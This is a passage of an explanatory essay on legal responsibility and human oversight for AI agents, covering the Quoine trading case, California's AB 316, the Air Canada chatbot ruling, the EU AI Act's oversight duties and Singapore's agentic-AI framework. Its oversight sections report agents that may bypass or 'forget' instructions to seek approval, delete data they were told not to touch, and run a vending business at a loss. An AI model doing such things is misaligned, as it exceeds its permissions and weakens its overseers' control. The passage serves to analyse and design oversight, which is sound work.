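If Singapore had enacted article 8 before 2017, a court would first have had to attribute the purchases to someone. The Singapore courts treated the two customers as the buyers, but Quoine's software had placed the orders and Quoine controlled its settings. Mance found it odd that the trial had focused on the customers when the mistake was really Quoine's. If the purchases are attributed to the customers, article 8's first condition is probably met, because one customer said it had never contemplated trading at such prices, and the trial judge accepted this and found it understandable.

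The second condition is harder to decide. B2C2 had no actual knowledge until the morning, so Quoine would have to show that B2C2 should have known that the buyers did not expect these trades. UNCITRAL explains that this depends on what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. If that means Boonen's situation when he wrote the program, or B2C2's overnight with no sign of trouble, the answer is no, in line with the majority, but if it means the situation of someone watching the trades happen, the answer is yes, in line with Mance. Article 8 does not settle which situation applies, because the drafters left out the rule on state of mind.

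The condition in article 8 seems to concern what B2C2 knew or should have known at the time of the trades. Quoine could argue that it also covers what B2C2 learned later, because the article stops a party from relying on an action, and B2C2 was relying on the trades when it sued, by which time it knew. But on that reading, every supplier would lose its bargain as soon as the customer complained.

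Article 8 would have removed two of Quoine's other difficulties, because it does not require a mistake about a term of the contract or proof that anybody tried to exploit a mistake. However, it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and UNCITRAL accepts that the rules of a trading platform can contain such an agreement. Every user of the exchange had accepted that filled orders were irreversible. A court could easily read this as an agreement that even unexpected trades would stand, in which case article 8 would not apply.

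So article 8 would probably not have changed the result. It might have if the exchange's rules had not covered reversing trades and the court had adopted Mance's view of knowledge.

### Terms that businesses can write for themselves

Because article 7 puts the parties' own agreement first, businesses can do a good deal without waiting for national legislation on automated contracting, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect to take time. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* contains terms that businesses could adopt. They are preparing these terms for the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms, in a joint project with UNCITRAL. The text of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the Institute has not approved.

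Like the Model Law, the draft starts from the rule that whoever uses a system bears the legal effects of what it does. It then gives the parties four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome.

| Option | What releases the user | Position of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| A | The outcome meets the contract's definition of "unexpected" | Has no say |
| B | The user promptly objects that it could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party agrees | Can refuse |
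| C | The outcome meets the definition; the user must promptly say whether it rejects or accepts the action | Has no say |
| D | The outcome meets the definition and the user promptly rejects the action; otherwise the user is bound | Has no say |

None of these options depends, as article 8 does, on whether the other party knew or should have known about the error. Under A, C and D, a supplier that honestly filled an order could lose the sale. Options C and D also let the user choose whether to keep the bargain. If the hospital's agent orders 4,000 vials, the hospital can accept the order and resell the surplus if the price of insulin jumps the next morning, or reject the order if the price falls. The prompt notice requirement limits this advantage but does not remove it. A supplier would do better to insist on option B or to add article 8's condition about what the supplier knew or should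 have known.

Much also depends on how the contract defines an unexpected outcome. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner call this one of the hardest parts of automated contracting and suggest three definitions: actions outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract, actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, and actions that deviate from the parameters or objectives the user gave the system.

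These definitions give different answers for the trades on Quoine's exchange. Every program there did what someone had programmed it to do, so a price of 10 bitcoin was probably not unexpected under the third definition. It was almost certainly unexpected under the second. Under the first, the answer would depend on whether the contract set a limit on prices. For example, a limit of twice the previous day's rate would have settled the dispute without the need to establish what Boonen was thinking.

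### Harm to people outside the contract

These terms bind only the businesses that accept them. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car usually has no agreement with the company that wrote its software, so she must rely on the law of torts, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

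The argument would have relied on the rules on causation. To win a negligence case in California, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The defendant can sometimes reply that an independent event came between his carelessness and the injury. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered and a stranger deliberately pushes someone in, the builder may argue that the stranger caused the injury. A software company might try to argue that its own AI caused an injury in the same way.

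*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with an argument of this kind. It cites Air Canada as a company that tried, in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline refused because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

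The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the customer $812.02 in damages and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

California's law would probably prevent a company from making Air Canada's first argument, which treats the chatbot as someone else so that the airline isn't responsible for what it said. A company could probably still make the second argument, that Moffatt was careless, because the statute lets defendants present evidence about other people's fault. That argument might even matter under article 8 of the Model Law, if it applied. Moffatt could rely on the chatbot's promise unless he knew, or should have known, that the airline did not expect its chatbot to make it. A link to a page that contradicted the promise is only weak evidence that he should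 have known, because the airline's own chatbot had just explained the policy to him.

### What a defendant can still argue in California

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote on the bill, illustrates the new rule with an invented company, XYZ Corp. XYZ sells navigation software for self-driving cars and advertises it as extensively tested. But to save money, it skipped several recommended safety steps and did not adequately test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates when it should stop, and severely injures a pedestrian.

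The pedestrian can prove negligence without any new law. XYZ owed her a duty of care and broke it by skipping the tests. The accident would not have happened without the defective software, and navigation software obviously has to cope with road closures. Before the new law, XYZ might still have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause, but the law now bars that argument. The California Assembly expects her claim to succeed if she proves that XYZ designed or tested the software badly.

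XYZ can still argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for not fitting a manual override. According to the analysis, California law would then reduce what the pedestrian recovers in proportion to the carmaker's share of the fault. XYZ can also dispute any part of her case, for example by arguing that its testing was reasonable, that something other than the software caused the collision, or that nobody could have foreseen such an accident. The first and last arguments are weak here, because XYZ skipped recommended steps and road closures are common.

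Suppose, however, that XYZ had followed every recommended step and tested the software in hundreds of construction zones, and that the car accelerated because of a combination of shadows and road markings that no reasonable test would have included. XYZ could not tell the jury that the software acted on its own. But it could make much the same argument about its own conduct by saying that it had taken proper care and that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The pedestrian might then lose her negligence claim. She would need a claim that does not depend on fault, such as one under the strict liability rules for defective products.

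The Assembly's analysis describes the bill as an attempt to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the enacted text expressly permits evidence about foreseeability. The two are compatible if a defendant may show that nobody could have foreseen the accident, but may not deny causing it solely on the ground that the AI acted independently. Judges will have to decide which of these points a witness's testimony supports, and the distinction may be hard to draw.

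The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned in June 2025 that courts might exclude any evidence about the AI that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate then added the clause that preserves this evidence. TechNet continued to object that the bill would in effect create strict liability. That seems wrong, because a plaintiff still has to prove every element of her case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out.

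A better criticism is that the law does very little. The California Assembly acknowledged that no court had tested the forbidden defence. Companies that were sued over harm from AI had relied on other arguments, such as freedom of speech or the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Supporters answered that the matter was worth settling early. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, said that courts had taken 25 years to apply the same product liability rules to Amazon's marketplace as to a corner shop. The Assembly had passed the bill by 70 votes to 1 before the Senate amended it.

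The law also does not specify whether the developer, a company that modified the AI, or its user is responsible. All three lose the same defence, but each can still present evidence that another was at fault. This matters when an agent built by one company and run by another enters a third company's systems, as happened in 2026. The Model Law attributes each action to the person who used the system, but only for contracts. Neither text requires any of these companies to appoint a person to watch the agent, and UNCITRAL expressly leaves human oversight to other laws on AI.

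## The human overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight during use only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and credit scoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Regardless of how many refunds it sent, the shop's refund agent would probably not need an overseer under these rules.

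A company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk class by adding a human to the process. The reason given in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, is that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The company must provide human oversight because the system is high-risk.

### Who builds the controls and who supplies the person

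The Act splits the task between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, must build it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Built-in safeguards might include limits that the system itself cannot override and mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer, which the Act's preamble mentions in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

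When the provider hands over the system, its design must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
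- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

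These requirements come close to the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour. Uber gave its test operator training and the power to brake, but removed the colleague who might have supported her. Article 26 at least makes support part of the deployer's duty, but it lets the deployer decide how to organise the work and sets no maximum caseload. Article 14 specifies the number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

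The Act's definition of a deployer, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes, covers any person or organisation using a system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. A self-employed loan broker could therefore be both deployer and overseer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on the Act's separate transparency rules, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, even without technical control. If regulators apply the same test to high-risk systems, a bank could not avoid the duty to supply an overseer by having a contractor run the software.

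### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's duties as well. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways for this to happen:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

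Suppose a bank buys an assistant that summarises documents, then uses it to score loan applicants. Because the bank has changed the system's purpose, it is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must make sure the system meets article 14, even though another company built it and may be the only one that understands how it fails.

The 2026 amendments try to address this by requiring the original company to cooperate with the bank, even though it is no longer the provider of that specific system. Where relevant, the company must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank technical access for testing. Without this information, an overseer at the bank would struggle to know which failures to watch for.

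But the original company need not hand over anything if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its assistant into a high-risk system. This seems fair to a company that never wanted its product used to score borrowers. If the bank ignores the warning, it still has the provider's duties and must meet them without the company's help. It would be more sensible for the bank to buy a different system, which may be what the legislators intended.

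It may also be hard to tell whether a change is substantial enough to make the deployer a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this point and on how responsibilities are divided between companies.

### Who pays when oversight fails

The penalties fall on organisations, not on the overseer as such. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "operators". In the Act, unlike in the rest of this discussion, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An employee whom a bank assigns to watch its credit system is none of these, so the bank risks the penalty. The self-employed broker also risks one, but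 as the deployer.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office can impose fines for the systems it supervises directly, and can add daily payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

The Act adds no penalty of its own for the overseer, but it doesn't give her the kind of immunity that Britain gives a user-in-charge. Her employer may still discipline her, and she is still subject to any criminal or civil law on careless work in her country. Not adding a penalty is reasonable, since the organisation decides how many cases she gets, what she sees on her screen and whether she can stop the system without asking anyone.

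Article 26 requires the bank to assign a suitable person and support her, but it doesn't require her to catch every error. If a well-trained reviewer with enough time misses one bad decision, the bank has probably complied with article 26, and the applicant would have to seek a remedy under other law. If the bank gave her so little time that nobody could have caught it, she probably lacked the necessary support, so the bank's own conduct is at issue.

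### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 25 and 26, for systems in the listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products |
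| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems used by private organisations may stay exempt for much longer. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells even a single copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption refers to operators, a term that includes deployers, so a bank using that model would apparently not have to assign an overseer either.

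The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied to AI systems of every kind. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change the stricter requirement in article 26 that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary training.

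### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose Marta works for a bank that uses a high-risk system to decide on personal loans. Each decision comes to her before the bank tells the applicant. She has 400 decisions to get through in eight hours, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she works without a break, or 63 if she takes an hour off.

The bank's overseer still has some of the abilities listed in article 14. The bank trained her before she started, so she knows, for instance, that the system handles irregular incomes badly. She has time to press the stop button, although applicants will then have to wait. She can also remain aware that people defer to machines, but this may achieve little because awareness doesn't give her time to check anything.

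Interpreting the output is harder. In 72 seconds Marta can read the score and the main reasons for it, but she does not have time to check three months of bank statements to see whether the system misread the applicant's salary. She may interpret the output correctly without knowing that it is based on a wrong figure.

The overseer can formally override any decision, but if checking one properly takes 12 minutes, she uses up the time allotted for ten. Accepting a decision takes a second, and a manager will notice a growing queue sooner than a wrongly refused loan.

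Marta sees one application at a time, which makes anomalies hard to detect. If the system starts refusing twice as many people from one district, each refusal may still look reasonable. She could notice the increase on a chart, but someone would have to build it.

She could instead spend 30 seconds on each of 380 decisions, which would leave 17,400 seconds for the other 20, or 14.5 minutes each. That is enough for a real check, provided she picks the right 20. Suppose 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, or eight a day. If she picks at random, her 20 will include an average of 0.4 wrong decisions a day, or two in a working week. If the system flags cases for her and the flags cover half of the errors, she will check four of the eight properly and spend only 30 seconds on each of the other four, which the system rated as high-confidence.

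### Deference, and how to measure it

Unlike Uber's test operator, who stopped looking at the road, Marta looks at every decision, but she is still likely to accept the wrong ones. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendation. It is understandable in her position, because the system is right 98 times in 100 and she seldom learns when she was wrong to agree.

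Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but it only requires that the overseer be enabled to remain aware of it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued more generally that people are unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopted the algorithm.

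Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A deployer that wants to know how many its overseer catches has to measure it, and obvious measures such as accuracy are misleading. If Marta approved all 400 cases without reading them, she would be right in 392, an accuracy of 98 per cent, but she would catch none of the eight errors.

A better method is to add decisions known to be wrong to her queue, using invented applicants so that nobody is harmed. If she catches 5 of 20, the best estimate is that she catches a quarter of errors, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. If she catches 25 of 100, the range narrows to between 17 and 35 per cent. The bank also has to make the planted errors resemble the ones its system really makes, because cruder errors would be easier to catch and would make her seem better at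 the job than she is.

The bank could test improvements the same way. It might show half of its reviewers the application before the score, so that they form their own view first, or halve that group's caseload, and then compare how many planted errors each group catches. It should also count how often each group overturns good decisions, since reviewers can catch more errors just by overturning more decisions.

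Suppose the bank does this and finds that Marta catches a quarter of the wrong decisions, so that on an ordinary day she stops two and lets six through. Wrong decisions that get past the reviewer are now a foreseeable kind of harm, and the bank knows how many to expect. If it keeps the 72-second limit anyway, it can be asked to justify that choice, whatever one thinks of Marta's work.

Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require such a test, and a bank that never runs one will not have the figure. This seems to me the weakest point in the scheme.

 

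### From decisions to a stream of actions

Suppose the bank replaces the scoring system with an agent that handles each loan from start to finish. The agent requests documents, reads them, updates the customer's record, writes to employers, consults a credit agency, decides, sends the letter and pays out the money. If it takes 40 actions per application, Marta has to watch 16,000 actions in her eight hours, which leaves her 1.8 seconds for each.

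The overseer can no longer review the agent's outputs one by one, and even if she had the time, the abilities in article 14 would be harder to apply. To interpret an output correctly, she has to know what the output is. An entry of "€1,900" in an income field means little unless she also sees the payslip the agent took it from several steps earlier. Some outputs also cannot be reversed. She can correct the record, but she cannot recall an email that sent one customer's payslip to another customer's employer. The stop button is supposed to halt the system in a safe state, but if the agent has paid out a loan and not yet recorded it, stopping it may leave the bank worse off than letting it finish.

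Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without humans. The Act as a whole assumes, they say, that a system's boundary can be drawn when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among clearly defined roles. These assumptions may hold for a credit-scoring system but become "brittle" for an agent that plans, uses outside tools and adapts as it goes. Agents also widen the gaps in knowledge between the company that makes the underlying model, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it. The overseer usually works for the company that uses it.

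The opening example is an office vending machine that Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to anyone who asked, and once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The machine lost money over the month. An overseer who checked one discount would have seen nothing alarming, because the failure was in the pattern of decisions.

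Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "chief executive", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. Since several things changed at once, the improvement doesn't show how much the oversight contributed. It also didn't carry over to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, so article 14 would not apply to it, but a bank that tested its loan agent only on its own staff could also wrongly assume that good results there would carry over to customers.

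### What proportionate oversight could mean

The Act's defenders can reasonably point to Article 14, which requires oversight commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It does not oblige Marta to approve 16,000 actions. The provider could let the agent collect documents freely, but require her approval before it refuses a loan, pays out more than a set amount or writes to anyone outside the bank for the first time. If 30 actions a day need her approval, she has 16 minutes for each. The provider could also hold outgoing emails for an hour so that she can cancel them, and design the agent to stop only between complete transactions.

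With these changes, Marta can again use most of the abilities in article 14. But much of the work has moved from her to whoever chose the conditions. If the agent misreads an income and approves a small loan that the customer can't afford, the case never reaches her. Some philosophers would say that a person's responsibility lies mainly in setting such rules beforehand.

Another limit of the reply is that oversight must be commensurate with risk and autonomy, so a more autonomous agent in a riskier setting requires more of it, even when oversight is difficult. The first paragraph of article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. If no arrangement of approvals, delays and limits achieves that for a particular agent, the natural reading is that the provider may not sell it for that use.

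It is uncertain whether regulators will read it so strictly. The provider makes the first judgement about what is proportionate, and has an interest in an agent that rarely stops to ask. The amended Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on articles 14, 25 and 26. The amendments also add "Agentic AI", as an emerging technology, to a list that bodies assessing high-risk systems must use when they apply for official recognition. This may help ensure that some assessors understand agents, but it doesn't specify how many of an agent's actions a person like Marta has to see.

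## Singapore's division of roles for companies that deploy agents

The EU AI Act requires a bank to assign an overseer to a high-risk system, but includes little about the rest of the bank's staff. Singapore has published more detailed advice on who inside a company should do what. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), emphasised that humans are "ultimately accountable" for agents. The newest version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5, which came out on 20 May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA last updated it on 5 June.

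Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* noted of the January version, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. In October the government told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Because the framework is only advice, it can cover far more than the EU's oversight rules. It applies to any organisation that deploys an agent built on generative AI, so it would cover the shop's refund agent.

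### Duties for four groups

IMDA suggests how a company might divide the work, while accepting that every company has its own structure.

- Key decision makers, such as board members and heads of department, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, what data the agents may reach, and how staff should escalate problems.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people how to use them.
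- Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the company's own agents to find weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the company's policies and report faults promptly.

Singapore's framework assigns responsibility for the largest decisions to the people who have the power to make them. Uber's test operator could brake, but she could not bring back the second operator or change how the software handled emergencies. Under the framework, managers and product teams would be responsible for decisions like those and would have to explain them.

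The four lists omit the power to switch the agent off and the duty to explain a mistake to someone it has harmed. IMDA advises companies to have a way of taking a faulty agent offline, but a company that copied the lists into job descriptions would still have to decide who may use it. Users should get the details of a human contact, which helps a customer with a complaint but not someone who never used the agent, such as an employer who receives a stranger's payslip from a bank's loan agent.

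IMDA also says that both the organisation and the humans who oversee its agents "remain accountable", but doesn't specify whether they must explain, accept blame or pay. This vagueness matters most for users. It suggests that companies tell customers what the customers are responsible for, such as double-checking all the information an agent gives them. Air Canada argued similarly that Jake Moffatt should have followed its chatbot's link to the correct policy. Advising customers to check is sensible, but a company could easily use that advice to blame them for its own mistakes.

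### What the company has to get from its suppliers

Few companies build every part of an agent themselves. A hospital's ordering agent might use one company's model, another's software platform and a third's connection to the medicine catalogue. IMDA leaves the companies to divide their duties by contract, and recommends paying particular attention to security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contracts leave gaps, the hospital should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

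The hospital should also ask what the agent can do and how the supplier handles data. It should look for features such as a log of the tools the agent used and access keys that open only the systems the agent needs. If the supplier can't offer these, the hospital could find another supplier, build its own agent, or keep this agent away from sensitive data.

Large companies can follow this advice more easily than small ones. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default restricts agents that come with its suppliers' software to that software. A clinic with ten staff will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. The amended EU AI Act requires some suppliers to hand over documentation and disclose known failures, whereas a clinic in Singapore can only ask for these. But the clinic can keep the agent away from patient records, which may protect it better than a promise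 in a contract.

### A wrong filing deadline

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three coordinated agents to draft research sections for internal reports. IMDA describes how the firm divides responsibility for them among four roles. The use case owner confirms the system suits its purpose, remains accountable for its responsible use, and ensures appropriate human oversight. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and monitors the system. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

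Suppose the system writes that companies have twelve months to file a certain tax return. In March the authorities cut the period to nine months, but the system took its figure from an old memo. Mei, a tax specialist, approves the draft. A colleague relies on it, and a return goes in late.

Mei is the most obvious candidate for blame, because her job was to check the draft for accuracy. If she approved it without looking anything up, she is at fault. If she compared it with the memo and found that they matched, she did check it, but the memo was the source of the error.

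The AI Factory would have to explain why the system could still use an expired memo. This kind of harm is foreseeable, and other companies have dealt with it. While developing a system for filling in security questionnaires, Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, found that its agent relied on expired documents. The company added information such as version numbers and expiry dates, and restricted the system to current documents.

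The technology risk team's role is only to advise, so if it warned the AI Factory about old memos, it fulfilled its responsibility. The use case owner is responsible for the oversight as a whole. If the specialists had five minutes for each section, she should have known that they could not check the drafts properly.

Dividing responsibility this way makes an investigation easier, because each person has a different decision to explain. But PwC also supplies the system with standard templates, which it updates when regulations change, and none of the four role descriptions includes that task. If the wrong deadline had come from a template, the use case owner would probably have had to answer for it by default.

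Several checks in a row may also catch fewer errors than expected. If the AI Factory's filters catch half of all errors and the specialists catch half of the rest, a quarter get through. This assumes the specialists can see what the filters missed. When both rely on the same memo, every mistake in the memo gets through.

### Tying each agent to someone

To investigate an agent's mistake, people need to know which agent made it and whom the agent was acting for. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. It says the company should tie this identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person, and keep a central list of all its agents and their permissions.

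Of the three options, only a human user is certain to give an investigator someone to question. Suppose the agent that orders insulin is tied to a supervising agent, which is tied to a pharmacy department with 40 staff. An investigator would know which department to call but not which person to question. The identity rule doesn't expressly require the chain to end with a named person, and it would be better if it did.

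Singapore's government also seems to want a person to answer for what an agent does. The minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament on 4 November that "agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for each agent. Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, has proposed a national registry where other parties could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. The government supports her aims but has not decided whether such a registry is needed.

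A public registry could help settle disputes like the one over 4,000 vials of insulin. If the supplier could look up the hospital's agent and see that it had authority to order no more than 100 vials, it could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Permissions that a user can pass on

As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends that users not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a payroll clerk who is allowed to see only her own department's salaries could not use an agent to read the directors' salaries. Without this rule, users could get round the company's controls by asking an agent. The company should also record who delegated what, and should normally prevent the agent from passing its permissions on.

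But a user's own permissions are often too broad for an agent. The clerk may be allowed to delete any of 3,000 records but might delete only two in a typical week. An agent with the same permission could delete all 3,000 in minutes. So IMDA also recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for the task, and only for a limited time or session.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a new authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payout. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. Suppose salaries come to $500,000 and the director allows a margin of 4 per cent. The agent can't pay out more than $520,000, but the company needs another check to catch an overpayment of $15,000, which would fall within the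 limit. The director can be asked why she chose that margin, just as Colonel Novak could be asked why she chose six hours and an empty valley.

The rule is harder to apply when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to help it. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle either case well. A company can at least test for leaks. The property company City Developments Limited had a consultancy, Knovel, log in to its internal system through seven accounts with different access rights and try to get information that each account was not supposed to see. For instance, the testers used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue.

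### When the agent has to ask

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything that a company's agents do. It recommends requiring human approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about medical care;
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting data;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
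- anything above a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum price for purchases.

If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

Dayos, an automation company, used similar criteria to sort its employees' requests for IT support. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of them without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

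The sorting depends on judgements that can be wrong. Dayos lets the agent reset passwords because it considers the harm from a mistake small and fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a reviewer might not discover the mistake for two weeks. The impostor might read the employee's files before the company changes the password again, and that harm can't be reversed.

IMDA also wants companies to check whether their human reviewers are effective, which articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not expressly require. It suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent does, and how quickly they decide. A very low rejection rate or very fast decisions may mean reviewers are approving everything without thinking.

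These figures are easy to collect but can mislead. At Marta's bank, eight of the 400 decisions each day are wrong, and a perfect reviewer would overturn exactly those eight. A reviewer who overturned eight at random would have the same 2 per cent rejection rate but would catch a wrong decision only about once every six days. The bank could tell the two reviewers apart by planting errors for them to find.

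IMDA prefers technical controls to written instructions for limiting what an agent can do. An agent that has been told not to delete a database can still delete it if its access permissions allow it. Teo made the same point in October, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The advice is especially relevant to OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. IMDA warns that such an assistant may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval.

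### One word for different people

A company that writes these rules down also has to name people's roles, and may borrow the names from its model supplier's documents. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions they should follow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names five roles for the user, based on how much she leaves to the agent. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver signs off on important steps, and an observer watches and can stop the agent.

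Suppose Harbour, a small accountancy firm, builds a drafting agent on another company's model, and its employee Ravi uses the agent to write reports.

| Scheme | Word | Whom it names | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Deployer | The organisation that puts the agent to use | Harbour |
| IMDA | User | A person who interacts with the agent or uses its output | Ravi |
| Anthropic's constitution | Operator | Whoever builds a product or service on Claude | Harbour |
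| Anthropic's constitution | User | Whoever instructs Claude within that product | Ravi |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Developer | Whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models | Harbour |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | User | Whoever uses that application | Ravi |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer | The user, depending on his involvement | Ravi |

"Operator" means Harbour in Anthropic's constitution but Ravi in the paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Uber's operator was an employee in the driving seat. An operator under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is a licensed organisation, and the EU AI Act's definition includes importers and distributors. "Developer" is also ambiguous. It means Harbour in OpenAI's Model Spec, while a "model developer" in the Singapore framework is the company that made the underlying model.

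IMDA cites the paper on levels of autonomy but describes four kinds of human involvement instead of five. In "Agent proposes, human operates", the human approves every action, while an "approver" in the paper approves only some. If Harbour's policy required "the operator" to approve each report, Ravi might think it meant the firm's managers, while they thought it meant him. Harbour could avoid this by naming a specific role, such as "the employee who requested the report".

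### Agents that obeyed strangers

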